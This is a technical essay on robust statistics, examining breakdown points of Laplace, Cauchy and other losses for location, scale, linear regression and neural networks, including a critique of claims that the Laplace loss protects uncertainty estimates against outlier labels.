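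A bad scale estimate does not affect the centre under the Laplace loss, because the scale multiplies all the distances by the same factor and so cannot change which centre is best. In the joint fit with Huber's loss, one false reading of 1000 moved the centre to about 21, because the inflated scale widened the range in which readings influence the centre in proportion to their distance from it. The Laplace loss has no such range.

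The Laplace distribution has a heavier tail than the normal, and analysts often call it heavy-tailed. Probabilists use the term more strictly, for tails that fall more slowly than any exponential, and the Laplace tail does not. Making the tail somewhat heavier is not enough to protect the scale, because for a density proportional to exp(−|r|^p), r·ψ(r) is p·|r|^p, which is unbounded for every p above zero. r·ψ(r) levels off if the tail falls as a power of r, as it does for the Student t.

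### Where the machine-learning claim comes from

Nair, Hochgeschwender and Olivares-Mendez (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation*, trained neural networks to predict a value and its uncertainty when some of the training labels are wrong. They chose the Laplace loss "because of its high breakaway point", their name for the breakdown point, and took this to mean that it can handle a high proportion of outliers. In a 2020 notebook, *Regression Uncertainty Robustness*, Nair had compared Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy losses on a toy data set. He assessed the fitted lines but not the fitted scales, and found that the Laplace and Cauchy lines avoided the corrupted labels better than the Gaussian line.

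For the high breakdown point, the 2022 paper cites a tutorial for roboticists by Bosse, Agamennoni and Gilitschenski (2016), *Robust Estimation and Applications in Robotics*. The tutorial gives 50% for the Laplace loss, but its Laplace loss is the absolute error multiplied by a constant. The analyst fixes the scale in advance, and there is no log s term to estimate it. The 50% figure is also for a one-dimensional location model, in which every observation directly measures the same unknown number.

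The networks of Nair and colleagues, by contrast, predict a scale and have many parameters. A symmetric convex loss with a bounded score has a breakdown point of one half for a single centre, but Marusic and colleagues note that a bounded score is generally not enough with several unknowns. In regression, for example, one corrupted input can break an absolute-error fit.

### How the tutorial arrives at its figures

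Bosse and colleagues read their breakdown points off maximum bias curves, which plot the maximum bias b(ε) against the share of outliers. For a single centre, they compute the curve from an equation that, in terms of the score ψ, reads

(1 − ε) · E[ψ(Z − θ)] + ε = 0

Here ε is the share of outliers, Z is a genuine reading, E is the average over genuine readings, and θ is how far the outliers have moved the estimate from the true value of 0. The first term is the pull of the genuine data back towards 0. The second is the pull of the outliers, assuming each pulls with a force of 1.

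For the Laplace loss, that assumption holds exactly. If the genuine readings are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the equation gives θ = 0.14 when 10% of the data are outliers and θ = 0.97 when 40% are. The equation has no finite solution at 50%, so the tutorial's figure is correct. Huber's loss with a cut-off of 1 also has a largest pull of 1 and has the same breakdown point of 50%.

The tutorial gives much lower breakdown points for two redescending losses, about 25% for the Cauchy and 10% for the Welsch. These figures conflict with Huber's theorems, under which the Cauchy loss has a breakdown point of one half and losses that level off typically fall slightly below that. The assumed force of 1 explains most of the discrepancy. In the tutorial's scaling, with the width of each loss set to 1, the largest pull is 0.5 for the Cauchy and 0.43 for the Welsch. Solving the equation with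 a force of 1 gives breakdown points of 27% and 12.5%, close to the tutorial's rounded figures. Using each loss's own largest pull instead raises them to 42% and 25%.

| Loss (width 1, normal data) | Tutorial | Equation, outliers pull with 1 | Equation, outliers pull with the loss's own maximum | Global minimum of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Huber | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
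| Cauchy | about 25% | 27% | 42% | 50% |
| Welsch | about 10% | 12.5% | 25% | 37% |

The rest of the gap comes from treating the outliers' pull as constant. A Cauchy outlier pulls with its full 0.5 only when it is exactly 1 away from the estimate. If the outlier stays in that position, the estimate moves towards it and stops, so the error is finite. To make the error arbitrarily large, the outlier has to be far away, where its pull on an estimate among the genuine readings is almost zero. The equation suits losses whose pull never decreases with distance, such as the Laplace and Huber losses.

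The last column comes from comparing total losses, as in the previous section. The Welsch loss's breakdown point of 37% is lower than usual because a width of 1 is narrow for data with a standard deviation of 1. A Welsch loss three times as wide has a breakdown point of about 47%.

So the figure that Nair and colleagues relied on holds for the centre, but the tutorial's comparison overstates the Laplace loss's advantage over its rivals. For a single centre with a known scale, the Cauchy loss does equally well. When the scale has to be estimated too, the Cauchy fit has a breakdown point of one half for both the centre and the scale, while the Laplace fit has it only for the centre.

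### What an outlier does to the gradients

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. For a network that predicts a centre μ and a scale s for each input, the Laplace loss on one label y is log(2s) + |y − μ|/s. Its derivatives are

∂ℓ/∂μ = −sign(y − μ)/s

∂ℓ/∂s = 1/s − |y − μ|/s²

Suppose the network currently predicts μ = 10 and s = 0.38. A label of 10.7 gives a gradient of −2.6 for the centre and −2.2 for the scale. A label of 1000 gives the same gradient for the centre but about −6,850 for the scale, roughly 3,000 times as much. The scale gradient is negative in both cases, so training raises s. The three main losses compare as follows in terms of r.

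| Loss | Gradient for the centre | Gradient for the scale | What a distant outlier can make unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −r/s | (1 − r²)/s | both |
| Laplace | −sign(r)/s | (1 − \|r\|)/s | the scale only |
| Cauchy | −2r/(s(1 + r²)) | (1 − r²)/(s(1 + r²)) | neither |

These limits hold for a fixed s. If the network predicts a tiny scale, the factor 1/s makes even the bounded gradients large. The code in Nair's notebook keeps s from falling below one millionth, which prevents division by zero but still allows a centre gradient of a million. Predicting log s instead of s, a common choice, removes that factor from the scale gradient, which becomes 1 − |r|, but an outlier can still make its magnitude arbitrarily large.

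Nair and colleagues state that the Laplace loss never decreases as s grows. The derivative with respect to s, given above, shows that this is true only when |y − μ| is at most s. At the fitted scale of 0.38, four of the ten clean readings are further than that from the centre, and for them the loss falls as s grows. Some readings must always lie further out than the best s, because the gradients add up to zero there. For an outlier, the loss keeps falling until s equals its distance from the centre. Nair and colleagues also expect the heavy tail to limit the effect of outliers on both the predicted value and the uncertainty, but in the worst case it limits only the effect on the predicted value.

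The bounded gradient for the centre is also less of a safeguard in a network than in a simple fit. In the paper's depth-estimation network, one final layer produces both outputs, so they share all the earlier layers. The gradient for a shared weight w is

∂ℓ/∂w = (∂ℓ/∂μ)·(∂μ/∂w) + (∂ℓ/∂s)·(∂s/∂w)

The second term can be arbitrarily large, so an outlier that affects only the scale can still change weights that the centre depends on. Nair and colleagues trained this network with Adam, an algorithm that divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. This limits the damage from any one step, but it does not move the minimum of the loss.

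### The experiments

In their tests, Nair and colleagues used a "breakaway point" instead of the classical definition of breakdown. They defined it as the percentage of outliers after which an estimator "predicts statistically wrong outputs", and applied it separately to the predicted value and the predicted uncertainty.

Their main test used a sine wave with noise that increases from left to right, so a good network has to learn a different uncertainty for each part of the curve. The network had four fully connected layers of 100 units. They raised the share of outliers from zero to 50% and compared four methods:

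- a network trained with the Gaussian loss
- an ensemble, which combines several such networks trained separately
- evidential regression, in which a network predicts the parameters of a distribution over the centre and the variance
- a network trained with the Laplace loss

They measured the accuracy of the predicted values by the root mean square error, and the quality of the uncertainty estimates by the interval score. The interval score adds the width of the predicted 95% interval to a penalty for each observation outside it, so intervals that are too wide or too narrow score badly.

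At 10% outliers, the Gaussian network and the ensemble reached their breakaway points for the predicted value, and evidential regression reached its breakaway point for the uncertainty. The Laplace network did best on both measures, and the paper reports no threshold for it. Nair and colleagues concluded that the predicted value and its uncertainty have different breakaway points, which agrees with the theory for a single centre and scale. They describe the Laplace uncertainty at 10% outliers as "not that degraded", a weaker claim than saying it was unaffected.

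The Laplace network's interval score was comparable to those of the other methods on all nine standard regression data sets tested, and its prediction error was comparable on eight. This suggests that using the Laplace loss sacrifices little performance on ordinary data.

The largest test was monocular depth estimation, in which a network predicts the distance to every pixel from a single colour image. The training data were about 27,000 indoor images from NYU-Depth-v2, with depths measured by a Kinect camera. Such cameras return no depth for some pixels, and the standard version of the data set fills these gaps. Nair and colleagues added outliers to the cleaned depths by simulating the camera's noise, trained each method three times, and tested on clean depths.

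The outliers made all three methods in this test worse. Prediction error worsened most for evidential regression, interval score worsened most for the Gaussian network, and the Laplace network changed least on both. The Laplace network was also the only method whose uncertainty clearly separated the indoor images from outdoor street scenes unlike anything in its training data.

These results are good evidence that the Laplace loss works better than the Gaussian loss on errors like those of a depth camera. Those errors are limited in size because no wall in a room is very far away, so a scale that grows in proportion to the average distance may grow only a little.

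### What simulated outliers can show

A simulation tests only some placements of the outliers, all at finite distances. It can show that outliers do at least a certain amount of damage, but good results cannot establish a breakdown point, because the breakdown point depends on the worst case.

The 10% threshold for the Gaussian network would have been lower with more distant outliers. For a single centre, the Gaussian loss breaks down with one outlier at any sample size, but in a simulation the visible damage depends on the outliers' distance as well as their share. If 5% of the labels at some input are wrong by 2 units in the same direction, the average there moves by 0.1, which hardly shows in a plot of errors. If they are wrong by 1000 units, it moves by 50. Nair and colleagues varied the share of outliers but not their distance, so their threshold is the share at which outliers of one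 particular kind became noticeable.

A better test keeps the share of outliers fixed and moves them further and further away, as in the table of the ten readings. When the false reading goes from 100 to 1000 to 10,000, the Laplace scale grows about tenfold each time, while the centre does not change. Such steady growth is strong evidence of breakdown, but a plateau is weaker evidence of safety because outliers placed elsewhere might do more harm.

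In simulations, a loss can work well with a larger share of outliers than its breakdown point, as the tutorial's own experiments show. Bosse and colleagues simulated two laser scanners in a room of 10 by 20 metres and estimated the rotation and shift that align one scan with the other. They added extra noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre to between 0% and 90% of the distance measurements, compared with 3 centimetres for the ordinary noise, and ran 2,000 scans at each share. All the robust losses did better than least squares. The Cauchy loss gave satisfactory results even at very high shares of outliers, although the tutorial lists its breakdown point as about 25%.

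Neither 25% nor the correct 50% predicts this result. The extra noise was as likely to lengthen a measurement as to shorten it, so the errors largely cancelled, but an opponent would have pushed them all the same way. Someone choosing a loss by the tutorial's breakdown points would pick Laplace or Huber instead of Cauchy, the choice this experiment supports. For scattered sensor noise, the experiment seems the better guide.

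Simulation studies of neural networks have to use substitutes for the worst case. Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, adapts the regression breakdown point to networks and computes it for several configurations and types of contamination. In his simulations he uses a proxy for the breakdown rate, along with the error on new data and the number of training steps, and concludes that the results favour training with robust losses. This conclusion is about typical performance, so it can hold even if a single label can ruin the scale.

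## Regression: corrupted responses and corrupted inputs

The Laplace loss has a breakdown point of one half for a single centre. In linear regression, where the centre changes with one or more inputs, the breakdown point is lower and depends on the inputs and on whether they can be corrupted as well as the responses.

Each observation pairs a response y with a list of inputs x, and the model is

y = x′β + error

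where β holds the unknown coefficients and x′β multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds the results. An intercept is the coefficient of an input that always equals 1. If that constant is the only input, minimising the sum of absolute residuals gives the median. With more inputs it gives the least-absolute-deviation (LAD) fit, which is the maximum likelihood fit for Laplace errors. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, traces the method to Edgeworth, who improved a proposal of Boscovich in 1887.

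Suppose the ten readings came at times t = 1 to 10, in the order listed. The LAD line is then 9.2 + 0.15t. It passes through four readings and misses the other six by a total of 0.45.

### One false input

A leverage point is an observation with an extreme input. Least squares has an exact measure of leverage, which is how far the fitted value at a point moves when that point's own response rises by one unit. For a line with an intercept it is

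h = 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average time. The reading at time 10 has a leverage of 0.35. If someone types its time as 100, its leverage becomes 0.99, and the least squares line passes almost exactly through it.

If the corrupted point is at a time X above 25, the LAD line passes exactly through it, whatever its response. When a line misses the point, rotating the line about time 5 towards it shrinks the residual there by X − 5 per unit change in slope. The nine genuine readings are at times 1 to 9, and their distances from time 5 add up to 20, so their residuals grow by at most 20 in total. Since X − 5 is more than 20, the rotation keeps reducing the total loss until the line meets the point.

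If the opponent replaces the tenth reading with a response of 1000 at time 100, the LAD line runs through that point and the reading at time 5, and its slope rises from 0.15 to 10.4. For any large response Y at time 100, the slope is (Y − 9.9)/95, which grows without limit as Y increases. The same replacement works at any sample size, because the opponent can always choose an X that outweighs the genuine inputs. When inputs can be corrupted, the breakdown point of LAD regression is therefore 1/n, the same as for least squares.

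The Laplace score is bounded, but in regression an observation's pull on a coefficient is its score multiplied by its input, and the input has no bound. Huber's loss has the same weakness. Mizera and Müller note that every M-estimator whose score never decreases has a breakdown point of 1/n when inputs can be corrupted.

### False responses, trusted inputs

In a planned experiment, the analyst sets the inputs, and labels such as "treated" and "control" seldom contain gross errors. Mizera and Müller argue that for such data the definition of the breakdown point should allow only the responses to be corrupted. The inputs then stay at times 1 to 10, and the LAD line tolerates a larger share of outliers than it does when the inputs can also be corrupted.

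| Readings replaced by 1000 | LAD line |
|---|---|
| none | 9.2 + 0.15t |
| time 10 | 9.1 + 0.167t |
| times 9 and 10 | 9.0 + 0.2t |
| times 8, 9 and 10 | −415 + 141t |

Replacing 1000 with a billion in the second and third rows does not change the fitted lines. By contrast, a single response of 1000 at time 10 raises the least squares slope from 0.16 to 54.

We can find how many false responses LAD regression can tolerate by comparing the total loss when the coefficients are 0 with the total loss when they are s·b, where b is any direction in which the coefficients could move and s is a large number.

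1. The residual of a genuine observation changes from |y| to |y − s·x′b|. It rises by at least s·|x′b| − 2|y|.
2. The residual of a false observation falls by at most s·|x′b|.
3. The total loss therefore rises by at least s·(Σ|x′b| over the genuine observations − Σ|x′b| over the false ones) − 2Σ|y|, where the last sum runs over the genuine responses.
4. If the genuine sum is larger than the false sum in every direction, this is positive for all large s, so the estimate stays bounded.
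5. If the false sum is larger in some direction b, the opponent sets each false response to s·x′b, exactly on the false line. Staying near 0 now costs more than moving to s·b, and the estimate follows s without limit.

So m false responses can break the fit when, for some direction b other than 0,

Σ|x′b| over the m false observations ≥ Σ|x′b| over the rest

Mizera and Müller prove that the smallest such m, divided by n, is exactly the breakdown point of LAD regression, whatever the responses are. The opponent's best strategy is to corrupt the observations with the largest |x′b|.

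In *Minimum Sum of Distances Estimator*, Sharon, Wright and Ma derive the same condition from the slope of the total loss and turn it into an algorithm. They show that only finitely many of the infinitely many directions need checking. For a line with an intercept, these are the rotations about each observed input. For each input, the algorithm sorts the distances to the other inputs and counts how many of the largest it takes to reach half of their total.

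If the line rotates about time 3, the ten readings lie at distances of 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 from the pivot. The two largest distances add up to 13 and the rest to 18, so corrupting two readings is not enough. The three largest add up to 18 and the rest to 13, so corrupting three is enough. No other pivot lets the opponent succeed with two, so the breakdown point is 3/10.

### Thresholds for common inputs

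In large samples, the condition becomes a calculation about the distribution of the inputs. Suppose first that there is one input, uniform on [−1, 1], and no intercept. Then |x| is uniform on [0, 1], and the opponent corrupts the share ε with the largest |x|. The remaining observations have |x| below 1 − ε and hold a share (1 − ε)² of the total. The fit breaks when they hold half:

(1 − ε)² = 1/2, which gives ε = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29

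The Hodges–Lehmann estimate has the same breakdown point because it leads to the same equation. He, Jureckova and colleagues (1988), in *Tail Behavior of Regression Estimators and Their Breakdown Points*, give 0.29289 as the limit for equally spaced inputs on [0, 1]. They used this result to correct what they called a common misapprehension that LAD regression is very robust when the inputs are fixed. Donoho and Huber's 1983 paper had put the breakdown point of LAD regression at 1/2 when only the responses are corrupted.

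An intercept gives the opponent more choice, because the false line can now pivot anywhere. Suppose it pivots at an input c between 0.27 and 1. The observations furthest from c are those near −1. Comparing the share ε nearest to −1 with half the total distance gives

ε(1 + c) − ε² = (1 + c²)/4, so ε = (1 + c − √(2c))/2

This is smallest at c = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Pivots closer to the middle need larger shares.

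When LAD regression fits a line with an intercept, its breakdown point cannot exceed about 1/4, however the inputs are arranged. We can show this by sorting the inputs and splitting them into four equal groups with averages A, B, C and D, from smallest to largest.

- If the opponent corrupts the top group and pivots at the boundary between the two lowest groups, the false sum minus the genuine sum is proportional to A + D − B − C.
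- If the opponent corrupts the bottom group and pivots at the boundary between the two highest groups, the difference is proportional to B + C − A − D.

One of these is always at least zero, so corrupting a quarter of the responses is enough to break the fit. Mizera and Müller credit this bound to Morgenthaler and Ellis's *Leverage and breakdown in L1 regression* (1992), which showed that some designs reach it with any number of inputs. Equally spaced inputs reach it, and so does a design with half of the observations at each end of the range. In an example by Sharon and colleagues, the LAD line through 40 points breaks when the ten leftmost responses are false but still fits well when nine are. A common remedy is to fit by least squares, discard the points with the largest residuals and refit, but this failed with the same nine false responses.

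Now let the inputs be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance. In every direction b, x′b is then normal too, so one calculation covers any fixed number of inputs. For a standard normal Z with density φ, the observations with |Z| above a threshold u contribute 2φ(u) to the average of |Z|, and all observations together contribute 2φ(0). The false observations reach half of the total when

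exp(−u²/2) = 1/2, which gives u = √(2 log 2) ≈ 1.18

About 23.9% of observations lie beyond that threshold. Adding an intercept does not lower this share, because the worst pivot is still at the centre of the inputs.

The same number, about 0.239, appears in coding theory. A sender multiplies a message, a list of real numbers, by a matrix with many more rows than columns and transmits the result. Some of the transmitted numbers arrive with arbitrary errors. The receiver looks for the message that minimises the sum of absolute errors. This is LAD regression, with the matrix as the inputs and the received numbers as the responses. It is called linear-programming decoding because the minimisation is a linear program. In 2007, Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, found this sharp threshold on the share of errors the method tolerates when the matrix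 has normal entries.

### Losses that grow more slowly

In the condition for LAD regression, observations with large inputs count for more. Mizera and Müller show that this effect weakens as the loss grows more slowly. They describe growth by an exponent r. If doubling a large residual multiplies the loss by about 2ʳ, the exponent is r. It is 1 for the absolute error and Huber's loss and 0 for the Cauchy loss. For exponents from 0 to 1, under mild conditions on the loss, m false responses can break the fit when, to within one observation,

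Σ|x′b|ʳ over the false observations ≥ Σ|x′b|ʳ over the rest

The case of r = 0 is easiest to see from the Cauchy loss. When the coefficients move to s·b for a large s, a genuine observation's loss rises by about 2·log(s) + 2·log|x′b|. The first term is the same for every observation and grows with s, while the second depends on the input but stays fixed, so it becomes negligible next to the first. Each observation then counts equally, except any with x′b = 0, which lie on both lines and don't count.

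| Exponent r | Example | One uniform input, no intercept | Normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | absolute error, Huber | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 1/2 | square root of the absolute error | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 0 | Cauchy | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Cauchy loss reaches the highest breakdown point possible for a regression-equivariant estimator, one whose estimate shifts by b when someone adds x′b to every response. That limit is

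⌊(n − k + 1)/2⌋ / n

where k is the largest number of observations with x′b = 0 for the same direction b. It follows from the argument that gave one half for a single centre. Adding x′b leaves k responses unchanged, so the opponent needs half of the others. For a line through the ten readings, k is 1 and the limit is 5/10, which the Cauchy fit attains and the LAD fit, at 3/10, does not.

The limit can be much lower when the inputs are group labels. Suppose 100 observations fall into ten equal groups and the model estimates one centre per group. The opponent can break the estimate by replacing half of the responses in one group, which is five responses, so the breakdown point is 5% for every loss from absolute error to Cauchy. Mizera and Müller show that the smallest group sets the limit in all such designs.

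The Cauchy result applies to the global minimum of the loss, which can be hard to find in regression (see the section on likelihoods). Mizera and Müller say that the result extends, with small changes, to fitting the scale jointly with the coefficients.

Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Redescending Regression with q-Polynomial Losses*, a paper from November 2026, also rank Cauchy-type losses above absolute-error, Huber and log-cosh losses when the inputs are fixed. (The log-cosh loss is a smooth version of the absolute error.) They propose a family that connects the Cauchy loss to the squared loss:

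ρ(r) = log(1 + r² + r⁴/2! + … + r²ᑫ/q!)

Here r is the scaled residual. With q = 1 this is the Cauchy loss, and as q grows it approaches r². For any finite q, the loss grows only like 2q·log|r| for distant outliers, so its growth exponent is 0. With a known scale, every loss with finite q therefore has the same breakdown point as the Cauchy loss, even if it is almost quadratic over the range of ordinary residuals.

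The scale is again the least robust part of the fit. With the coefficients held fixed, the jointly fitted scale grows without bound once a share 1/(2q) of the residuals is extreme, which is 50% for q = 1 but only 5% for q = 10. Miao and colleagues choose q by comparing the likelihoods of the fitted models. In their simulations the average choice was 1 for Cauchy errors and 10, the largest value allowed, for normal errors, so clean data lead to the scale that tolerates the fewest outliers. Increasing the weight of the log-scale term restores the 50% threshold for every q, but they caution that this does not prove a breakdown point of one half for the scale and the coefficients together.

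A loss that grows more slowly does not raise the breakdown point against false inputs. Take nine genuine observations with inputs and responses of about 1 and no intercept, and let the opponent add a false point on a line with a slope of 100. Moving the fit to that slope raises the Cauchy loss of the genuine observations by about 83. The false point's loss at the original slope exceeds 83 once its input is about 10¹⁶ and its response about 10¹⁸, so one such point can move the fit to its line, and the breakdown point is 1/n. The LAD fit to the same data moves to that line as soon as the false input exceeds 9. An input of 10¹⁶ is easy to reject on sight, so the Cauchy loss is much safer in practice.

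### Estimators that tolerate false inputs

A single corrupted point can dominate the fit only if its loss can outweigh the combined loss of all the other points. Several estimators prevent this by ignoring the largest residuals or capping their loss.

Least median of squares, which Rousseeuw proposed in the 1984 paper, minimises the median of the squared residuals instead of their sum. For a line, this means finding the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that covers half of the observations. In the example with a response of 1000 at time 100, a strip of height 0.1 around the line 9.2 + 0.15t covers seven of the ten points. A strip that covers the false point and five genuine readings must be nearly 40 high, so the false point does not affect which line is chosen.

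Least trimmed squares chooses the fit that minimizes the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. When fitting a line to ten readings, the most robust choice is h = 6. Four false observations then cannot break the fit, even if their inputs are false too.

1. Six genuine readings remain, and some line fits them with a bounded sum of squares. The best sum over all lines is therefore bounded too.
2. The winning line passes close to at least six points. At most four of them are false, so it passes close to at least two genuine readings.
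3. Two genuine readings at different times pin down a line, so the estimate stays bounded.

With five false observations, any six points include a false one, so the argument fails at the first step. With a larger h, the same happens with fewer false observations. With a smaller h, false points can make up too much of the chosen subset. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points* proves in general that, with the right h, least trimmed squares reaches the highest breakdown point possible for regression-equivariant estimators. That limit is the same whether or not the inputs can be false.

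S-estimators minimise a robust estimate of the scale of the residuals. They use an M-estimator of scale with a bounded ρ, and with the target b set to half of the maximum, their breakdown point approaches one half. They are smoother than least median of squares, but still inefficient on clean data. MM-estimators, which Victor Yohai introduced in 1987, add a further step to recover efficiency. Lopuhaä (2025), in *Multivariate MM-estimators with auxiliary Scale for Linear Models with Structured Covariance Matrices*, extends them to repeated measurements on the same subjects. In ordinary regression the steps are:

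1. Fit the coefficients with a high-breakdown method, such as an S-estimator.
2. Compute a robust scale from the residuals and keep it fixed.
3. Starting from the first fit, minimise a second loss that also levels off but treats more of the residuals as ordinary.

The final fit can be a local minimum rather than the global one. Lopuhaä shows that any local minimum keeps the starting fit's high breakdown point if its total second loss is no higher than the starting fit's and if the second loss, divided by its maximum, never exceeds the first loss divided by its maximum. Tukey's loss meets the condition on the two losses when the cut-off is narrow in the second step and wide in the third.

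Miao and colleagues compared several of these estimators on 1,000 simulated data sets of 500 observations, with one normally distributed input and an intercept. The table gives each estimator's efficiency relative to least squares for normal errors and its mean squared error for Cauchy errors.

| Estimator | Breakdown point, false inputs allowed (large samples) | Efficiency, normal errors | Mean squared error, Cauchy errors |
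|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 1.00 | 11,168 |
| Huber | 0 | 0.96 | 0.013 |
| Least median of squares | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| Least trimmed squares | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.010 |
| S-estimator | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.009 |
| MM-estimator | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.011 |

Huber's loss does almost as well as the high-breakdown methods with Cauchy errors because no inputs were corrupted in this simulation. The figure for least trimmed squares was probably computed with a final step, common in software, that removes outliers and refits by least squares. Without this step, the method's efficiency for normal errors is about 7% in large samples.

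The MM-estimator has a high breakdown point and high efficiency, so the remaining difficulty is computation. LAD regression is a linear program that computers can solve quickly even for large data sets. Beliakov, Kelarev and Yearwood (2011) report in *Robust artificial neural networks and outlier detection* that finding the exact least trimmed squares or least median of squares fit is NP-hard. No known method is therefore fast in all cases. Each subset of h observations can produce its own local minimum. There are 210 subsets with ten observations and h = 6, and about 10²⁹ with 100 observations and h = 51.

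In practice, programs draw small random subsets, fit each one exactly, and keep the fit that works best for the rest of the data. The search succeeds if at least one subset is free of false observations. For a line, if half of the data are false, 17 random pairs give a 99% chance of this. A model with 20 coefficients needs nearly five million random subsets of 20 for the same chance. MM-estimators usually need such a search for their first step. The theoretical breakdown point of one half applies to the exact minimum, so a search that misses it may give much less protection.

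Ellis (1998), in *Instability of least squares, least absolute deviation and least median of squares*, points out that for both LAD regression and least median of squares, a slight change in some data sets can move the fitted plane a long way. The breakdown point does not measure this instability, because the estimate does not go to infinity.

### Errors that ignore the inputs

The thresholds of 0.24 to 0.29 assume an opponent who sees the inputs. Many real errors, such as those from a sensor that sometimes fails, don't depend on the inputs, and the LAD fit can tolerate far more of them.

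The difference is clearest for one input, no intercept and genuine responses that lie exactly on the true line. Let e be the error in a false response. The LAD fit then recovers the true line exactly if

|Σ sign(e)·x over the false observations| < Σ|x| over the genuine ones

The opponent makes the left side large by corrupting the observations with the largest |x| and giving each error the same sign as its input, so that no terms cancel and the left side becomes Σ|x|. With normal inputs, this gives the threshold of 0.239. If the false observations are chosen at random and the opponent controls only their values, the false and genuine observations have the same average |x|, and the threshold rises to one half.

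If the errors don't depend on the inputs, and the inputs are symmetric around zero, the terms on the left mostly cancel. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 responses are false and the inputs are standard normal. The left side is then a random sum with a standard deviation of about 97, while the 500 genuine observations contribute about 399 on the right. The LAD fit therefore almost always recovers the true slope exactly, even though 95% of the responses are false.

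With ordinary noise in the genuine responses, the estimate is no longer exact, but it still converges to the true slope for any share of false responses below 100%. For a fixed error e, the average of |e − bx| over symmetric inputs is convex in the slope error b and the same for b and −b, so it is smallest at b = 0. False responses therefore add noise to the estimate without shifting it in either direction, even if every one is a billion too high.

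An intercept lacks this protection. If all the false responses are too high, they push it up as they would a median, and the intercept breaks down when half the responses are false. The slope still does not move if the inputs are symmetric around zero.

Sharon and colleagues tested the LAD fit on a case between the two extremes, a simulated vehicle that estimates its position, direction and speed from satellite fixes. On average, about 11% of the fixes were wrong. The errors came in bursts and reached up to 400 metres. Each estimate used the latest 20 fixes, or 40 numbers, and the computed breakdown point ranged from 4 to 6 false numbers, depending on how the vehicle was moving. Sometimes there were more false numbers than that, but the position error still averaged 9 metres and never exceeded 55. A standard Kalman filter, which weights new measurements by their expected error, had an average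 error of 30 metres and a maximum of 157. Sharon and colleagues attribute the LAD fit's accuracy beyond its breakdown point to the fact that random errors rarely produce the worst case.

The worst-case count is also informative about random errors when their distribution has heavy tails. Xuming He and colleagues studied errors whose tails fall as a power of their size. As a grows, the chance that some fitted value is wrong by more than a falls roughly like a power of the chance that a single error exceeds a. For least squares this power is 1 however many observations there are, so a large sample gives no more protection against extreme errors than one observation. For LAD regression the power is at least the number of false responses that break the fit, which is 3 for the ten readings. If one error in a thousand exceeds some very large size, the chance of a fitted value that far off is roughly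 one in a billion or less.

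## Neural networks and classifiers

In linear regression, the same few coefficients must fit all the observations, so the genuine ones limit how an outlier can change the fit. A large neural network can have more weights than observations, so it can fit a false response while still fitting the genuine ones. A loss that protects an estimate of a centre or a line may therefore protect a network much less, and the damage does not always count as breakdown under the classical definition.

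### Weights and predictions

The classical definition for regression asks whether false data can send the coefficients to infinity. For a straight line this is a good question, because the coefficients go to infinity exactly when the predictions do. In a network the connection is loose. Take a network with one hidden unit:

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x)

The function max(0, ·) is the ReLU, a common activation function. Weights of 1 and 2 give a prediction of 2x for positive x, and so do weights of 1000 and 0.002. One weight can go to infinity in this way, while the other shrinks to zero, without changing any prediction.

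Bounded weights do not ensure that a network resists outliers either. Suppose training minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals (a trimmed loss) plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If at most n − h observations are false, at least h genuine ones remain, so a network with all its weights at zero has a bounded total loss, however extreme the outliers are. The fitted network's total loss is no higher, so its weights are bounded too. The breakdown point for the weights is therefore at least (n − h + 1)/n for any architecture. Yet Okuno and Yagishita (2023), in *Outlier-robust neural network training*, found that networks trained with a trimmed loss can still form sharp peaks at the outliers.

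The idea of judging a nonlinear model by its predictions has been traced to a 1992 paper by Arnold Stromberg and David Ruppert. In 1995 Shinichi Sakata and Halbert White argued that what counts as a bad fit has to depend on the kind of model. For example, a growth curve that always lies between 0 and 1 can never make an infinite prediction, but outliers can still make the fitted curve fall when it should rise.

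### Passing through every point

Suppose again that the ten readings came at times 1 to 10, and that someone entered the last one as 1000. A network with one hidden layer of nine ReLU units can produce a curve made of straight segments, with a kink at each of the times 1 to 9, which is enough to pass through all ten points. Every residual is zero, so the total loss is zero under the squared error, the absolute error, the Cauchy loss and Tukey's loss. No curve can have a lower total under any loss that is smallest at a residual of zero. By comparison, the line 9.2 + 0.15t, which fits the genuine readings well, has a total absolute error of 989.75.

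A single centre that moves towards the false reading fits the other nine readings worse. The flexible network can fit the false reading without losing accuracy on the others. Its predictions up to time 9 are unaffected, but at time 9.5 it predicts 505.3.

If the loss trims the largest residual, any curve through the nine genuine readings has a loss of zero, whether it passes through 10.7 or 1000 at time 10. The training algorithm therefore determines which of these curves the network learns.

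Fitting a scale as well makes the problem worse. At a residual of zero the Laplace loss is log(2s), which falls without limit as s shrinks. If a network predicts a separate scale for each input, it can drive the total loss to minus infinity by matching one response exactly and shrinking the scale there to zero. The Laplace scale can therefore collapse without any false data, although it is hard to collapse in a sample of ten readings.

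Real networks can fit arbitrary labels. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels, and standard image classifiers still learned them with no training errors. Whether a network does so on a given data set depends on its size, how far apart the data points are and how long training runs.

### Breakdown of the function

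Okuno and Yagishita measure a fitted function f by its higher-order variation:

C(f) = Σ wᵢ ∫ |∇ᵢf(x)|^q dx

Here ∇ᵢ is a derivative of order k, the integral is over the range of the inputs, and the weights wᵢ average the derivatives of that order. With k = 1 the measure is large for steep functions, and with k = 2 it is large for sharply curved ones. The functional breakdown point is the smallest share m/n of replaced observations that can make C(f) of the fitted function arbitrarily large. Two sets of network weights that give the same predictions have the same C.

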